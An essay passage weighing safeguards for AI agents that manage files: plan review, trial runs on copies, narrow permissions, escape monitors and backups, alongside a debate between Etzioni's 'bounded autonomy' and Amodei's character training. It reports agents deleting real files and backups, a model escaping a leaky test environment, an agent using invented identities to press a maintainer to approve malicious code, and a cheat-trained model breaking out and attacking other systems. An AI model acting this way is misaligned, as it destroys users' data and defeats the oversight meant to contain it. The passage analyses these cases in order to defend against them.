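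The planner has to estimate what people expect. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, used people's labels for plans to train a program that estimates how explicable a new plan will seem. This estimate guides a search that finds more explicable plans the longer it runs. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) measures how far a plan is from the nearest of several acceptable plans. Expectations also change as people watch, so *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) updates its estimate of them after each action. It notes, however, that comparing plans directly fails when the person's and the robot's models are of different kinds.

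Explicable planning gives up some of a planner's value, since a planner that kept close to its user's expectations might never have tried the bibliography. An expected plan can also be harmful. In the *mirror* example, the user expects the agent to delete *video*, and that deletion loses the file. The method protects people from surprises during the plan but not from consequences they failed to foresee.

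### Trial runs on a copy

A user can also let the agent work on a copy of the disk. This reveals effects that the action model leaves out, because the copy behaves like a real disk. A program can then compare the copy's files with the originals and list everything that has changed.

A language-model agent may behave differently if it is run again, so it is safer to copy the trial's results to the original than to rerun the agent there. This works well for code and documents, less well when other people have changed the original in the meantime, and not at all for e-mails and payments, which the agent can only pretend to send during a trial. A trial that ends in the afternoon would also miss the nightly *mirror* job.

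A test copy protects the original only if the two are separate. The agent that deleted about 48,000 project files in September 2026 was working on a test copy, but the copy contained pointers to the real files. Anthropic attributes the three incidents it reported in July partly to a similar fault, in which an outside company mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic admits it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the set-up of the environment itself.

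Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. They should also let the model look for ways out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. Instructions should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because a model that believes the second statement may mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models while it worked on these precautions, and some training environments were still out of use at the end of August.

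### Narrow permissions

An agent can't delete a file if the operating system blocks the command. Unlike a missing action in a planner's model, file permissions also restrict a language-model agent that can write its own programs. On the example disk, the owner could let the agent compress or delete *logs* and *video* but only read *results*.

Narrow permissions would have protected PocketOS's database regardless of what the agent believed about the staging environment. But someone has to know what each permission allows, and whoever runs a service has to enforce its limits. In the fitness class case, the assistant's owner could not have fixed the booking system, which let any user cancel anyone's reservation.

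Tight limits also stop useful work. An agent with no permission to delete anything cannot free enough space on the example disk. Users whose agent is constantly held up may give it broad access just to finish the job. Tightening limits can also take a company a lot of work. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work as part of a wider security effort, which included cutting the number of accounts with standing access and blocking outgoing network traffic by default.

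Monitoring can stop some unsafe actions that other safeguards miss. Anthropic has added a program that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Monitoring lets an agent keep wider permissions, but it works only if the monitor detects the attempt.

### Backups and commands that can be reversed

The other safeguards are meant to stop a bad plan from running. Backups are for the bad plans that run anyway, and they work no matter why the agent made its mistake.

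Backups have to be out of the agent's reach, and those at PocketOS were not. A mirrored tape has a similar weakness, because the mirror job repeats every deletion on it. Dated copies that neither the agent nor the mirror job can erase would survive both kinds of deletion.

Developers can also replace permanent deletion with a move to a holding folder, which somebody empties after a month. The held files still take up storage, so if the folder is on the same full disk, moving *logs* there frees no space. A planner would then need another way to reach the goal, and an obvious one would be to empty the folder. The folder must therefore be on another disk, or be one that the agent may not empty.

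Being able to undo actions can also make people less careful, as it did some developers whom Felder and colleagues interviewed. One developer skipped part of a plan and estimated that reading it would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Backups can restore files, but they can't recall an e-mail or make a leaked document secret again.

The next table applies the safeguards to three ways of doing damage on the example disk:

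| Safeguard | Agent deletes *results* with no copy | Nightly job erases the last copy of *video* | Deleting *video* breaks a colleague's web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads the plan | stops it if the reader knows the file's value | stops it if the reader remembers the job | stops it if the reader knows about the page |
| A program checks the plan | stops it if there is a rule about backups | misses it if the model omits the job | misses it if the model omits the page |
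| Explicable planning | usually stops it | no help | no help |
| Trial run on a copy | shows the loss | shows it only if the trial includes the nightly job | shows it only if the copy includes the page and someone opens it |
| No permission to delete *results* | stops it | no help | no help |
| Separate dated backups | restore the file | restore the file | restore the file once someone notices |

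Separate backups are the only safeguard that helps in every case without anyone having to foresee the problem. Backing up ordinary files is also relatively cheap, so it makes sense even for a user who trusts the agent.

### Limits around the agent or character within it?

In 1994, Etzioni and Weld wanted the softbot itself to refuse destructive changes. In the 2026 column for GeekWire, Etzioni puts the safeguards outside the agent, an approach he calls *bounded autonomy*. He writes that people should "bound what an agent can touch rather than what it wants". They set the limits in advance and enforce them with software that the model does not control. The agent can choose any route within those limits. Etzioni compares this to a circuit breaker, which protects a house from a surge whatever the cause.

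Etzioni disputes the hope that better training will be enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends a version of that approach in the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). As Etzioni quotes him, Amodei compares shaping Claude's character to a child forming an identity by imitating admirable characters in books. His goal for 2026 was a Claude that "almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution", the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave.

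Etzioni does not think it is good enough for an agent to "almost never" misbehave. An agent that does a million tasks a day and behaves well in 99.9% of them still misbehaves in a thousand. Safety training also doesn't help when people remove it from a model or use a model that never had it. A limit on what the agent can do works even if the model is mistaken. Anthropic told Claude in its prompt that it had no internet access, and Claude apparently believed this, but a properly sealed environment would have prevented access.

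Etzioni answers two objections. The first is that an agent could persuade people to lift the limits. In one test, an agent used invented identities to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused, but the AI Security Institute said the margin was narrow. Etzioni takes this as a reason for better technical barriers. The second is that agents act too quickly for people to stop them. Stock exchanges have the same problem and solve it by halting trading automatically.

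Etzioni is right that a limit is easier to test than an agent's character, and that it should not depend on the agent's judgement. The comparison with a circuit breaker is less convincing. A breaker only has to measure current, and too much current is always dangerous. A limit on deleting files has to distinguish files the user wants gone from files the user needs, and written rules have had this problem since the softbot. Limits also fail, as the environment left open to the internet did, so "almost never" describes them too. The column cites start-ups that sell such products, but their funding shows that customers are worried, not that the products work.

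An agent's character matters most when it chooses among the actions its limits allow. The agent on the example disk needs permission to delete something, and whoever sets the permissions may not know that *results* is irreplaceable. An agent that understands why people keep research data might ask before deleting it. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, doubt that AI can yet grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible. They propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. A falling coefficient would be good evidence for Amodei's approach.

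There is some evidence that training affects how safely an agent behaves. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to complete its task. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. This shows that bad training can make an agent more dangerous, but it is harder to show that good training makes one safe. Etzioni notes that during one of the incidents, Anthropic's newest model recognised that its target was real and stopped, though later than the company wanted. Anthropic blames the incidents on weak security and on the models' willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

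The two approaches work better together. Suppose training leaves a thousand violations a day, as in Etzioni's example, and the limits stop 99 out of every 100, so that ten get through. This assumes that the limits fail at random, which is reasonable for an agent that runs into them by accident. An agent searching for a way past the limits may find one gap and use it every time, so good character also helps make the limits effective.
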